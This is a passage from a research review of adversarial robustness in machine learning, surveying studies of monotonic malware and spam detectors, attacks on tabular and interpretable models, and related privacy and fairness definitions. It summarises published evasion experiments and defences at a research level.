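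PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, protects the people in the training data. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) split the sensitive records into separate parts and train a "teacher" model on each, with 250 teachers in the main experiments. The teachers vote on how to label some public data, the system adds random noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Only the student goes into use. Any one person's record can affect only one teacher (see also *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, 2018), so it has little influence on the outcome.

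The formal guarantee is differential privacy. For any two training sets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes of the training procedure M,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Papernot and colleagues achieved ε = 2.04 with 98% accuracy on a set of handwritten digits. At that ε, one training record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.7, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This inequality limits the effect of changing the training data. An applicant who lies to a finished model doesn't change that data, so the inequality doesn't limit the effect of the lie. For example, a rule that approves everyone who claims to have a job, written without looking at any data, is perfectly private, but an applicant can get approved by lying.

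PATE also has no mechanism specific to demographic traits. It fits better with another suggestion in Hall's article, that private models may resist data poisoning, because a poisoner tampers with training records. Zemel and colleagues distinguish privacy from fairness using a table of data, where privacy constrains the rows (people) and fairness constrains the columns (their attributes).

### Two fairness definitions that come closer

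Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In the original version, as Zemel and colleagues explain, the closer two people are, the closer their treatment must be, which limits change much as stability does. The effect depends on how closeness is measured. If the measure counts two applicants as nearly identical when they differ only in the job they claim, the model has to be stable in that claim. If it counts the job as an important difference, the model can give the job any number of points. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the ideal measure as specific to the task and open to public discussion. A bank worried about fraud would need a measure that also reflects how easy each entry is to fake, not only how relevant it is.

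The overlap is still useful because one search can look for both unfairness and vulnerability to attack. Ahmad and colleagues note that different verdicts for two inputs that differ only in a protected trait are evidence of unfairness, and that sensitivity to very few features makes a model prone to attack.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, allowing for everything else about them that would also have been different. Someone who falsifies an application changes only the recorded group. Suppose a bank believes that discrimination lowers women's recorded income enough to take 10 points off their credit scores, without affecting whether they repay, and adds 10 points for women to compensate. On the bank's assumptions, the score is counterfactually fair because the same person would score the same as a man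 or a woman. But a man who falsely records himself as a woman gains 10 points, so the score is not stable when only that entry changes.

### When the score ought to move

Stability is a drawback when a person's circumstances really do change. If the applicant in the example finds a salaried job, the risk of lending to them probably falls, but a score that caps the job at 10 points reflects little of that drop.

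Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about thresholds. A college that admits students above a certain grade has to treat some nearly identical students differently. To see how often abrupt changes are justified, they examined 258 places where a small change to the input flipped a published classifier's prediction. In 35 of them, nearby training examples had different labels. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, which suggests the model made a mistake, and the other 86 had too little data nearby to tell. So about one in five of the 172 flips with enough nearby data was probably right. These were small changes to any features, so the proportion may not carry over to large changes in a single one.

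It therefore makes sense to cap features that are easy to fake, as in the spam experiments, where follower counts and account age stayed uncapped. A lender can also make a feature harder to fake. If the bank calls employers to confirm each job claim, the job can keep its 40 points, and honest salaried applicants with 8 years at their address still get their loans.

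## Laboratory tests of monotonic malware detectors

Chen and colleagues constrained only a few features of their monotonic spam-account detector, and it lost little accuracy. Malware detectors have lost much more, partly because their designers usually constrain every feature. Researchers have measured this loss in several laboratory studies, and in some they also attacked the detectors to test whether the monotonicity guarantee holds in practice.

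### The first large study

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it, and 78% met that standard.

Sorting the features by how an attacker can change them reduced their number from about 200,000 to about 100,000. Some of the remaining features also carry less information than before. For example, the original data recorded which packer had disguised a program, but attackers can easily switch packers, so the monotonic detector uses only whether a program was packed. A signature counts as trusted only if the signer had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and the researchers recognised the signer as a well-known organisation.

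A detector in real use has to classify programs newer than the ones it was trained on. The researchers therefore chose five dates between March 2013 and June 2014. For each date, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans, labelled using the antivirus reports available by then, and tested on the next 40,000. On average, an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotonic detector, using the reduced features, caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap in detection rate ranged from 8 percentage points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

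Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the "cost of security". It combines the effects of the monotonic constraint and a smaller feature set, because the monotonic detector also had half as many features. Separating the two effects would take a third detector with the reduced features but no constraint, which the study doesn't include.

The researchers also ran no attacks. Their claim that the monotonic detector resists additions relies on the proof and on their judgement about which features are hard to change. Their statement that the ordinary detector has "essentially no security" against evasion is based on earlier work, in which an attacker who knew the model could evade a similar detector by changing five features on average.

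Incer and colleagues also combined a monotonic detector with an ordinary one, flagging a program if either detector flagged it. On data from November 2013, the monotonic detector caught 56% of malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and the combination caught 73% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker limited to the assumed changes can't get any of that 56% past the combined detector, but might get the other 17% past it.

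Averaged over all five dates, the combination caught 75%, about the same as the ordinary detector alone. Its guaranteed share was 56%, lower than the monotonic detector's 62%, because the monotonic half needs a stricter threshold to leave room for the other half's false alarms. A company would probably prefer the combination if it expects few attacks, but might not if it is under constant attack.

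The feature that the monotonic detector's trees used most often, by a wide margin, was a reputation warning from the antivirus company Symantec, based on how often other people's computers had run the program. The detector's accuracy therefore depended partly on another security product, which makes these detection rates harder to apply elsewhere.

### Attacks on constrained networks

In two other papers from 2018, researchers did attack their detectors. In one, Fleshman and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and let them add as much content as they liked. They tested MalConv (a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes), a linear malware detector that looks for short byte sequences, and linear spam filters trained on two collections of email. For each, they tested an ordinary version and one with no negative weights.

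| Model | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Linear malware detector | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Adding seven words was enough to get every message past the ordinary 2006 spam filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one. The monotonic constraint stopped these attacks completely, but it made the malware detectors miss more malware. When nobody was attacking, MalConv missed 11% of malware with the constraint and 3% without it.

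In theory no file should have evaded the constrained MalConv, yet 0.6% did. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value, and training had given that value a slightly suspicious weight, probably because the malicious files were shorter on average. Adding content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so reduced a suspicious feature. This shows that a guarantee can fail because of a detail outside the constrained weights. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's contribution at zero.

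Kouzemtchenko tested the same idea on 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. The ordinary and constrained networks had the same features and layout, but the constrained one trained for three times as long. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of the malware. When an attack could only add entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, 96.7% of the malware evaded the ordinary network and none evaded the constrained one. The constrained network had a false positive rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.21% for the ordinary one, so it raised more than three times as many false alarms.

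The same paper shows that a defence can resist attacks built against it and still fail against attacks built on another network. Kouzemtchenko also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, and it seemed to resist the attack well. The attack follows the network's slopes, which are how much the score changes as each feature changes, and distillation had only hidden them. When Kouzemtchenko built the disguised apps against the unprotected network instead, 95.3% of them also fooled the distilled one. A monotonic network doesn't have this weakness, because it resists additions even if the attacker can find its slopes.

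### Scoring a program while it runs

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky wanted monotonicity for a different reason. Their detectors classify a program from a log of its actions, and on a user's computer they have to do this while the program is still running. An ordinary detector may classify a program as malicious and then, moments later, as harmless. If new log entries can only raise the score, the verdict can change only once, from harmless to malicious.

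In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues trained monotonic detectors on 2.9 million logs and tested them on another 1.2 million. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. On complete logs, the ordinary network reached 99.9998%, and the monotonic versions reached between 98.7% and 99.4%.

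To test live detection, Chistyakov and colleagues gave each program the highest score it reached at any point in its log. The monotonic results stayed the same, because monotonic scores always peak at the end of the log, but the ordinary network fell to 51% on a sample of 1,000 logs. It had relied on signs of harmless behavior that often appeared only later in a log, so many harmless programs looked suspicious at first. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the ordinary network had trained only on complete logs, but it shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on complete logs and useless for live decisions. The researchers did not run an attack either.

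This study comes closest to connecting monotonicity with readability. The monotonic score tended to jump at log entries that an analyst would recognise as suspicious, such as a program setting itself to start automatically. In a ransomware example, the score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the rest of the files. An analyst can therefore see which events led to a verdict. But one of these networks has four hidden layers, and nobody could predict its score for a new program by reading the network. The evidence for this readability is also limited to a few selected logs, and the study didn't test whether analysts understood the detector better.

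### Features or constraint

Gimenez and colleagues come closer to separating the two changes that Incer and colleagues made together. Their data contained 67,000 malicious programs from 670 families and 16,611 harmless programs. They trained the detectors on 120 of the families and tested them on the other 550.

The researchers compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with a set of 40 that they picked because an attacker without the malware's source code would find them hard to reduce. They then ran eight query-only attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the percentage of programs that no attack got past the detector.

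| Detector | 40 chosen features | EMBER features |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 / 100 | 91.6 / 82.0 |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0 / 100 | 87.4 / 71.5 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 / 99.0 | 97.5 / 75.0 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 / 100 | 92.7 / 73.5 |
| Random forest | 94.6 / 98.5 | 96.2 / 81.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 / 93.5 | 88.6 / 0 |

The choice of features affected resistance much more than the constraint did. Switching from EMBER to the 40 chosen features raised the resistance of the ordinary boosted trees from 75% to 99%. The same switch raised the resistance of the nearest-neighbour detector, which labels a program like the most similar ones in its training data, from zero to 93.5%. Adding the constraint to the boosted trees then stopped only the last 1%, or two programs out of 200, and lowered AUC by 16 points.

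On the EMBER features, the monotonicity constraint made both types of detector easier to evade, probably because EMBER includes histograms, whose values an attacker can lower by adding text.

The next test compared defences on the EMBER features. Every defence could learn from 1,033 examples of disguised malware. Feature selection drops any feature whose value fell in those examples, and adversarial training adds the examples to the training data. The researchers tested ERDALT as a whole and also tested its two parts, the linear layer and the monotonic network, separately.

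| Defence | AUC | Not evaded |
|---|---|---|
| None, neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network alone | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer alone | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT, both parts | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Feature selection, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection, boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection, monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
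| Adversarial training, random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |

With the learned linear layer, the monotonicity constraint raised resistance from 91% to 96% but lowered AUC by 1.3 points. Without that layer, the constraint did harm. Dropping fragile features, however, stopped every attack even when the detector was not monotonic. Once those features were gone, adding the constraint to the boosted trees lowered AUC by 7 points with no measurable benefit.

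The constraint may still be useful, because an unconstrained detector that survives a minute of attack may fall to a longer attack or to an attacker who has the model. Gimenez and colleagues also report no test with a kind of attack left out of the training examples, so the defences may resist only the kinds they were trained on.

### Defences under stronger attacks

Such results can hold up badly for Android detectors. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, built a new full-knowledge attack and ran it on eight neural detectors, seven of which had some added protection. The attack changes the list of features rather than the app itself, and it can switch features off as well as on. With no limit on the number of changes, it succeeded between 94.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the detector.

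The best of them, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. In its designers' tests, none of 15 attacks succeeded more than about 17% of the time, even with no limit on changes. The new attack succeeded 36% of the time with at most ten changed features and 94.6% of the time with no limit. When the attack did not account for the second model, only 3.3% of the disguised apps got through. PAD-SMA also wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless apps, compared with 3.1% for the unprotected network.

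None of the eight detectors was monotonic or readable, so this study doesn't test either property. Its results do suggest treating ERDALT's 96% as a best case, since that figure comes from short, query-only attacks. A monotonic detector's guarantee would not have covered the attack in this study, because the attack could remove features as well as add them.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. Its detector makes random changes to a program's features, classifies the results and takes a vote. A statistical test then gives a probabilistic guarantee that the verdict will survive changes up to a certain size. The method works with both boosted trees and MalConv. But Gimenez and colleagues object to size limits in general, because malware authors don't care how much useless material they add as long as the program still works.

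### The same features with and without the constraint

The cleanest test so far is Herzog and colleagues' study of MalSets, the detector that keeps only the strongest evidence for each position in a list. They used 224,965 apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, gave it 400 newly labelled apps every month and tested it on 30 months of later apps, about a tenth of them malicious.

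The researchers compared linear, tree-based and neural detectors using the same 10,000 features, with and without the monotonicity constraint. They tested five attacks, ranging from blind guessing to attacks that used full knowledge of the model. Each attack only added code from harmless apps, up to 100 pieces per app. To run the attacks at this scale, the researchers calculated the results from records of how each piece of code changes an app's features.

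The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. The detectors in the last two rows use every text string extracted from an app.

| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, full-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0 |
| Linear, monotonic | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 0 |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 23.9 | 23.9 |
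| Neural network | 37.5 | 0 |
| Neural network, monotonic | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 2.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 |

No attack got malware past a monotonic detector that had previously caught it. However, the monotonicity constraint reduced F1 by 65% for the ordinary neural network, 37% for the boosted trees, 23% for the linear detector and 20% for MalSets. Even with the constraint, MalSets slightly outperformed the unconstrained boosted trees when there was no attack.

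The ordinary neural network here has the same basic layout as the one Kouzemtchenko tested in 2018, when the monotonic constraint seemed to reduce performance only slightly. The later test used newer apps in strict date order and about a fiftieth as many features. With ten times more features, the monotonic network's F1 rose only from 13.1 to 16.7, so the small feature list explains only part of the difference. The performance lost to monotonicity on one dataset is therefore not a reliable guide to the loss on another.

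The guarantee also matters less if the defender catches and labels disguised malware quickly. In a further experiment, the attacker disguised every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and analysts labelled some of them for the monthly retraining. The unconstrained version of MalSets learned from these, and its F1 recovered to 36.7, close to the monotonic version's 38.4. When the attacker disguised the apps more heavily, so that analysts were less likely to pick them for labelling, its F1 was 30.3. Even with quick labelling, the unconstrained version still misses about a quarter of the malware it would otherwise have caught, while the monotonic version loses none.

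### The little these tests reveal about readability

Most of the detectors in these studies are opaque. Only the linear ones could be called interpretable, and only loosely, because nobody can keep 10,000 weights in mind. But a typical app in Herzog and colleagues' data has only a few dozen of the 10,000 features, so an analyst could list the weights that contributed to a single verdict.

That partial readability gave no visible protection. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded the linear detector and most of the unconstrained neural networks every time, so the weaker attacks allow a better comparison. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector and added harmless code at random, 67% of the malware caught by the linear detector escaped. For the six neural networks from earlier work, the figure ranged from 12% to 98%. The linear detector was also slower to recover, and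 the attacker could still evade it every time after it was retrained on disguised apps.

The researchers included a second linear detector, SEC-SVM, which caps every weight so that no single feature can move the score far. This form of stability forces an attacker to add more features, which helps only if adding them is difficult. SEC-SVM also failed completely against a full-knowledge attacker who could add 100 pieces of code. Fleshman and colleagues report that in earlier tests by SEC-SVM's designers, a full-knowledge attacker who could only add features lowered its detection rate from 95% to 60%.

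Making the linear detector monotonic by forbidding negative weights cut the success rate of the full-knowledge attack from 100% to zero, but also lowered F1 by about 7 points. The detector remained as easy to interpret as before.

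## Laboratory tests of simple models on tabular data

Few of the malware detectors were simple enough for a person to read. Researchers working with tabular data have attacked readable models, including logistic regression and single decision trees, and compared them with boosted trees. In the broadest of these comparisons, logistic regression lost much less accuracy than the boosted trees, but the single decision tree did no better than the boosted trees.

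### Six models on 27 small datasets

The comparison comes from *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2026), which presents a prediction method called Howso. Howso predicts from the past records most relevant to a new case, so its owner can trace any prediction to particular records. It is related to nearest neighbours, which was also in the test. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability.

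The attack changes an item's features to make the model misclassify it, but keeps the altered item plausible by confining it to a region defined by the most similar training cases. The milder version uses one such case and the stronger version uses three, which leaves more room for changes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No attack | Milder attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
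| Logistic regression | 79.5 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| Single decision tree | 78.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6 | 75.7 | 43.6 |
| Howso | 81.9 | 73.7 | 59.6 |
| LightGBM | 83.5 | 71.7 | 61.9 |
| XGBoost | 83.4 | 69.1 | 63.3 |

Under the stronger attack, logistic regression lost 11 points of accuracy, XGBoost lost 20, and the single tree lost 22. Logistic regression started about 4 points behind XGBoost and finished 5 points ahead, so its smaller loss was not merely the result of lower starting accuracy. Nearest neighbours ranked first under the milder attack and last under the stronger one, so ranking models by a single attack setting can be misleading.

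The losses behind these averages differed widely between datasets. Logistic regression's median loss under the stronger attack was just under 7 points, but its average loss on its five worst datasets was 31 points. The test sets were also small, with 12 to 360 items. In the smallest, one item changes accuracy by 8 points.

All ten authors work at Howso, the company behind one of the tested methods. That probably doesn't explain the good result for logistic regression, since it lost less accuracy than Howso's method under both attacks. A bigger concern is that all six models faced the same type of attack, which may work better against some models than others. The paper also labels the stronger version of the attack "approx", so that version may have missed changes that would have worked. The test didn't include a neural network.

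### Why small changes move a linear score slowly

For linear models such as logistic regression, there is an exact formula for how much change an attacker needs. Let the score be w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x the list of features and b a constant, and let the decision change when the score crosses zero. Suppose the attacker can move every feature by up to ε. The best attack moves each one by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. A feature with weight w_j then shifts the score by ε|w_j|, and all of them together shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest uniform change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore

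ε* = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If the weights are 2 and −1 and the score is 6, both features have to move by 2. A smaller change always has a proportionally smaller effect.

Changing a feature has no effect on a decision tree's prediction until the feature crosses a threshold, at which point the prediction may flip. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, point out that a small change in the feature at the top of a tree can send an item into the other half of the tree, where completely different rules may apply. This could be why the single tree did much worse than logistic regression, although Hazard and colleagues did not test this explanation.

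The formula also shows that a linear model with many features can be fooled by changes too small to notice. If a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1, lowering every feature by 0.006 brings a score of 6 down to the decision threshold of 0.

### How a shorter model can be easier to beat

Sparse models, which use few features, are easier for people to read, but they can also reduce the number of features an attacker has to change. Suppose two detectors flag any item that scores 3 or more. One has a single yes-or-no feature worth 6 points, and the other has six features worth 1 point each. A malicious item with all the features scores 6 on both. The attacker can evade the sparse detector by removing one feature, which lowers the score to 0, but has to remove four features to lower the score to 2 on the other.

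The formula for uniform changes does not capture this difference. Both detectors leave the item 3 points above the threshold, and both have weights that sum to 6. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, the attacker would have to reduce each by half to reach either detector's threshold. The sum of the weights determines how well a linear model withstands many small changes, but the largest weights matter most when an attacker makes a few large changes.

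A common way to train a sparse linear model is to penalise the sum of its absolute weights, which is also the denominator of the formula. This penalty can therefore make a model use fewer features and better resist small changes across all features, but it can also leave the model dependent on one or two features that an attacker can fake outright.

Spreading the weight evenly helps only if the attacker has to make each change separately. If one edit removes four of the six suspicious features, the evenly weighted detector is no harder to beat than the sparse one. The sparse detector is the better choice if its one feature is very hard for the attacker to change, such as the lack of a trusted digital signature.

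Spammers exploited linear filters in this way long before most of the research in this report. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek attacked two filters that added up evidence from individual words. Without feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages to find the best words needed only 30.

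Ambra Demontis and co-authors later studied the conflict between sparsity and security directly in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2016), which proposes a training penalty that trades one off against the other. Demontis also worked on SEC-SVM, the detector with capped weights that failed in Herzog and colleagues' tests.

### Short rule lists

Rule lists are among the easiest models to read, but they have a provable weakness. For example, a list might clear any file with an installer, flag any remaining file that contacts an unknown server, and clear everything else. The author of a flagged file only has to add an installer to get it cleared, because the list applies the first rule before the second.

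Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for yes-or-no features in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They assume that each rule gives the majority verdict for the training cases it covers. If every rule tests one feature, changing one feature per case is enough to guarantee a certain amount of extra error, which grows with the number of cases whose correct verdict is the opposite of the first rule's. If rules can test up to l features together, and rule number I is the first to give the opposite verdict, the guarantee needs up to l + I − 1 changes per case. For example, it needs up to four changes if each rule tests two features and the third rule is the first to give the opposite verdict.

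The theorem is less damaging in practice than Hsu and colleagues' description of such models as "inherently vulnerable" suggests. It counts changes but does not account for how hard they are to make. If the first rule clears only programs signed by Microsoft, the one change that defeats the list is extremely hard to make. The proof also treats both kinds of error alike. When the first rule flags items as malicious, the guaranteed errors are harmless items altered to look malicious, which few attackers want. Finally, the theorem does not compare rule lists with opaque models, which may be just as fragile.

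Small trees have a compensating advantage, because software can list nearly all the accurate ones. Hsu and colleagues collected many sparse trees that were almost as accurate as the best one, then attacked the best one with full knowledge of it. The trees whose predictions differed most from those of the attacked tree tended to stay the most accurate under the attack. A company that discovers an attack could therefore switch to another tree without retraining.

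Replacing a model helps only if the new one disagrees with the original on the altered items. If two models give different verdicts on 10% of those items, their error rates on them can differ by at most 10 percentage points. An attacker may also prepare for several trees at once, though Hsu and colleagues consider this resource-intensive and sometimes impossible. Publishing many trees also reveals more about the training data than publishing one.

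### Training a points score to be robust

Moshkovitz and colleagues compared four readable models on 13 datasets: an ordinary tree, a tree trained to be robust, an ordinary points score, and a new points score they designed to be robust. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, they measured the smallest uniform change that flipped a correct decision, so a higher number means a more robust model. Six datasets had only yes-or-no features, and on these the trees automatically scored 0.5 by placing thresholds halfway between 0 and 1. The other seven datasets are more informative.

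| Dataset | Tree | Robust tree | Points score | Robust points score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Breast cancer | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Ionosphere | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Mammography | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Spam | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The ordinary points score beat the ordinary tree on three of these datasets and lost on four. The robust points score came first or tied for first on six, and it was usually short. On the spam data it had about 6 conditions, compared with 154 branching points in the tree.

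Its training method relies on monotonicity. Each condition in the score adds a point if a feature is at least a certain value, so raising a feature can't reduce the score. Before training, the method lowers every feature of each positive example by a small amount τ and raises every feature of each negative example by the same amount. If the finished score still classifies a lowered positive example correctly, it must also correctly classify any version of that example whose features have each fallen by τ or less. The same reasoning applies in reverse to negative examples.

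Some of this robustness came with lower accuracy. On the spam data, the robust points score was 79% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary tree. The diabetes score was the most robust of the four, but it was close to useless. It was 65% accurate, and a model that labelled everyone positive would have done as well, because 65% of the records were positive.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a feature's contribution can rise and fall, and then adds up the contributions. Explainable boosting machines, a well-known type, learn these curves by boosting. None of the comparisons in this section includes them, so the results don't show whether they resist attack better than ordinary boosted trees.

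Their structure does make the worst case easy to calculate. If no feature affects another's contribution, the owner can take one applicant, find the most favourable value that the applicant could fake for each feature, and add up the results. An attacker who has the model can do the same calculation. This shortcut fails for ordinary boosted models, and for explainable boosting machines that include pairs of interacting features, because the best value for one feature may depend on the others. The shortcut applies to one applicant at a time, so it doesn't contradict the result that checking every possible applicant is NP-hard even for a points score.

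### Opaque models differ widely from one another

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, found no typical level of robustness among nine opaque models. Comparing "interpretable" with "opaque" models assumes that each group has one. Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are foundation models. These large networks train in advance on artificial tables, then read a table of labelled examples whenever they make a prediction. The others were five neural networks designed for tables, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost.

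The attacker had full knowledge of each model, and the altered records had to obey rules about which values can occur together. Each cell below gives the percentage of positive cases the model classified correctly, first without an attack and then under the strongest attack.

| Model | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN (network) | 68.1 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
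| STG (network) | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 46.0 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
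| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |

On the loan data, one neural network, STG, kept most of its accuracy, while another, RLN, lost all of it. RLN was the worst model on loans but the second best on intensive-care survival. These gaps are much larger than the average gap between logistic regression and XGBoost in the Howso paper. A company that replaced RLN with a readable model might gain a lot of robustness on loans, but it might gain as much by switching to STG. Djilani and colleagues didn't test a readable model, so their results don't show which switch would be better.

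They also tried each model's altered records on the other models, which bears on Hall's proposal to run a simple model beside a complex one. Loan records altered to fool XGBoost cut its accuracy to 10.3%, but STG still classified 63.8% of them correctly, so comparing the two would have exposed many of the attacks. However, records altered to fool VIME also cut XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%. Whether a second model helps to detect attacks therefore depends heavily on which models are paired, and these tests don't show how well a points score or small tree would work as the second model.

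*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabICL and XGBoost on 24 datasets under eight kinds of manipulation, some of which corrupt the labelled examples instead of the item being classified. TabICL was at least as accurate as XGBoost under all eight, but it was already 2.6 points ahead before any manipulation. Its lead stayed between 2 and 4 points under most of them, so most of the manipulations changed the two models' accuracy by similar amounts.

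An attack can have a high success rate because almost any change to the input alters the model's predictions. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing an attack with random noise of the same size on two network traffic datasets. The attack trained a small neural network to imitate each model, then searched for changes that made the imitation misclassify. On one dataset, the largest changes flipped 65% of XGBoost's correct predictions, and noise flipped 26%. On the other, noise flipped TabICL's correct predictions almost as often as the attack did. The attacker could alter every feature, and nobody checked whether real network traffic could produce the altered values.

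### When a weak attack makes trees look strong

Models built from thresholds can appear robust because an attack is badly suited to them. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested random forests and XGBoost on one phishing dataset and three network traffic datasets. An attack called ZOO nudges each feature and measures how the model's score changes. XGBoost's score is flat between thresholds, so most nudges don't change it and give no information about which direction to move the feature.

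On the phishing data, XGBoost was 98.1% accurate without an attack and 98.0% accurate under ZOO, which searches using small nudges to the inputs, averaged over a range of attack strengths. Under Square Attack, which tries larger random changes and keeps those that work, the average fell to 36.2%. Giving ZOO more attempts didn't close the gap. Like XGBoost, single trees, rule lists and points scores with thresholds often give the same output when an input changes slightly, so a test that uses only small nudges could make them look robust too.

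Square Attack did not give a consistent ranking either. The random forest averaged 79.3% on the phishing data, far ahead of XGBoost, but on one of the traffic datasets it averaged 18.4%, behind XGBoost at 29.9%.

### Stable verdicts with unstable explanations

The same experiments show that an attack can change the explanation of a model's prediction without changing the prediction. Security analysts often decide which alerts to investigate using TreeSHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a tree model's score among its features. ZOO's changes left almost all of XGBoost's phishing predictions intact but altered how TreeSHAP divided the score.

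Rajhans and Khawarev measured this with an index that compares the shift in the explanation at each attack strength with the shift at the greatest strength. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means that most of the shift had already happened under weak attacks. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.11 and the random forest scored 0.29. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index doesn't measure the size of the shift. They didn't test whether the shift would lead analysts to make worse decisions.

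A readable model would only partly solve this problem. In a points score, an attacker can swap one 10-point reason for another without changing the verdict. But a feature's points change only when that feature changes, so an analyst comparing the two versions can see which entries the attacker altered. In a boosted model with interactions, changing one feature can also change how much of the score TreeSHAP assigns to features the attacker never touched.

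## Laboratory tests of deep networks built to be interpretable

A points score needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as a person's income. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, so for images and sound recordings researchers usually build a deep network with one stage that people can interpret. Two studies, one on music and one on images, found that these networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. In the image study, however, the ordinary network was more resistant after both kinds had trained on examples of attacks.

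### How the two main designs work

A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. A network g turns the input x into scores for a short list of named concepts, c = g(x), and a second function h, usually a simple one, turns those scores into the decision, h(c). Given a photo of a bird, g might score "curved beak" and "striped wing", and h would pick the species from those scores. In the original design, people label the training examples with the concepts so that g can learn them. In sequential training, developers train g first, then train h on its output. In joint training, they train both at once, so errors in predicting the species also affect how g learns to score the concepts.

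A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with stored examples. In ProtoPNet, the best-known design, an encoder network turns each patch of a bird photo into a list of numbers, which is compared with stored prototypes, each the encoding of a patch from a training photo. The similarity between two encodings at distance d is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so it is large when d is close to zero and approaches zero as d grows. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photo, and it predicts the species from a weighted sum of these values. A user can then see which part of the photo matched which part of a training photo.

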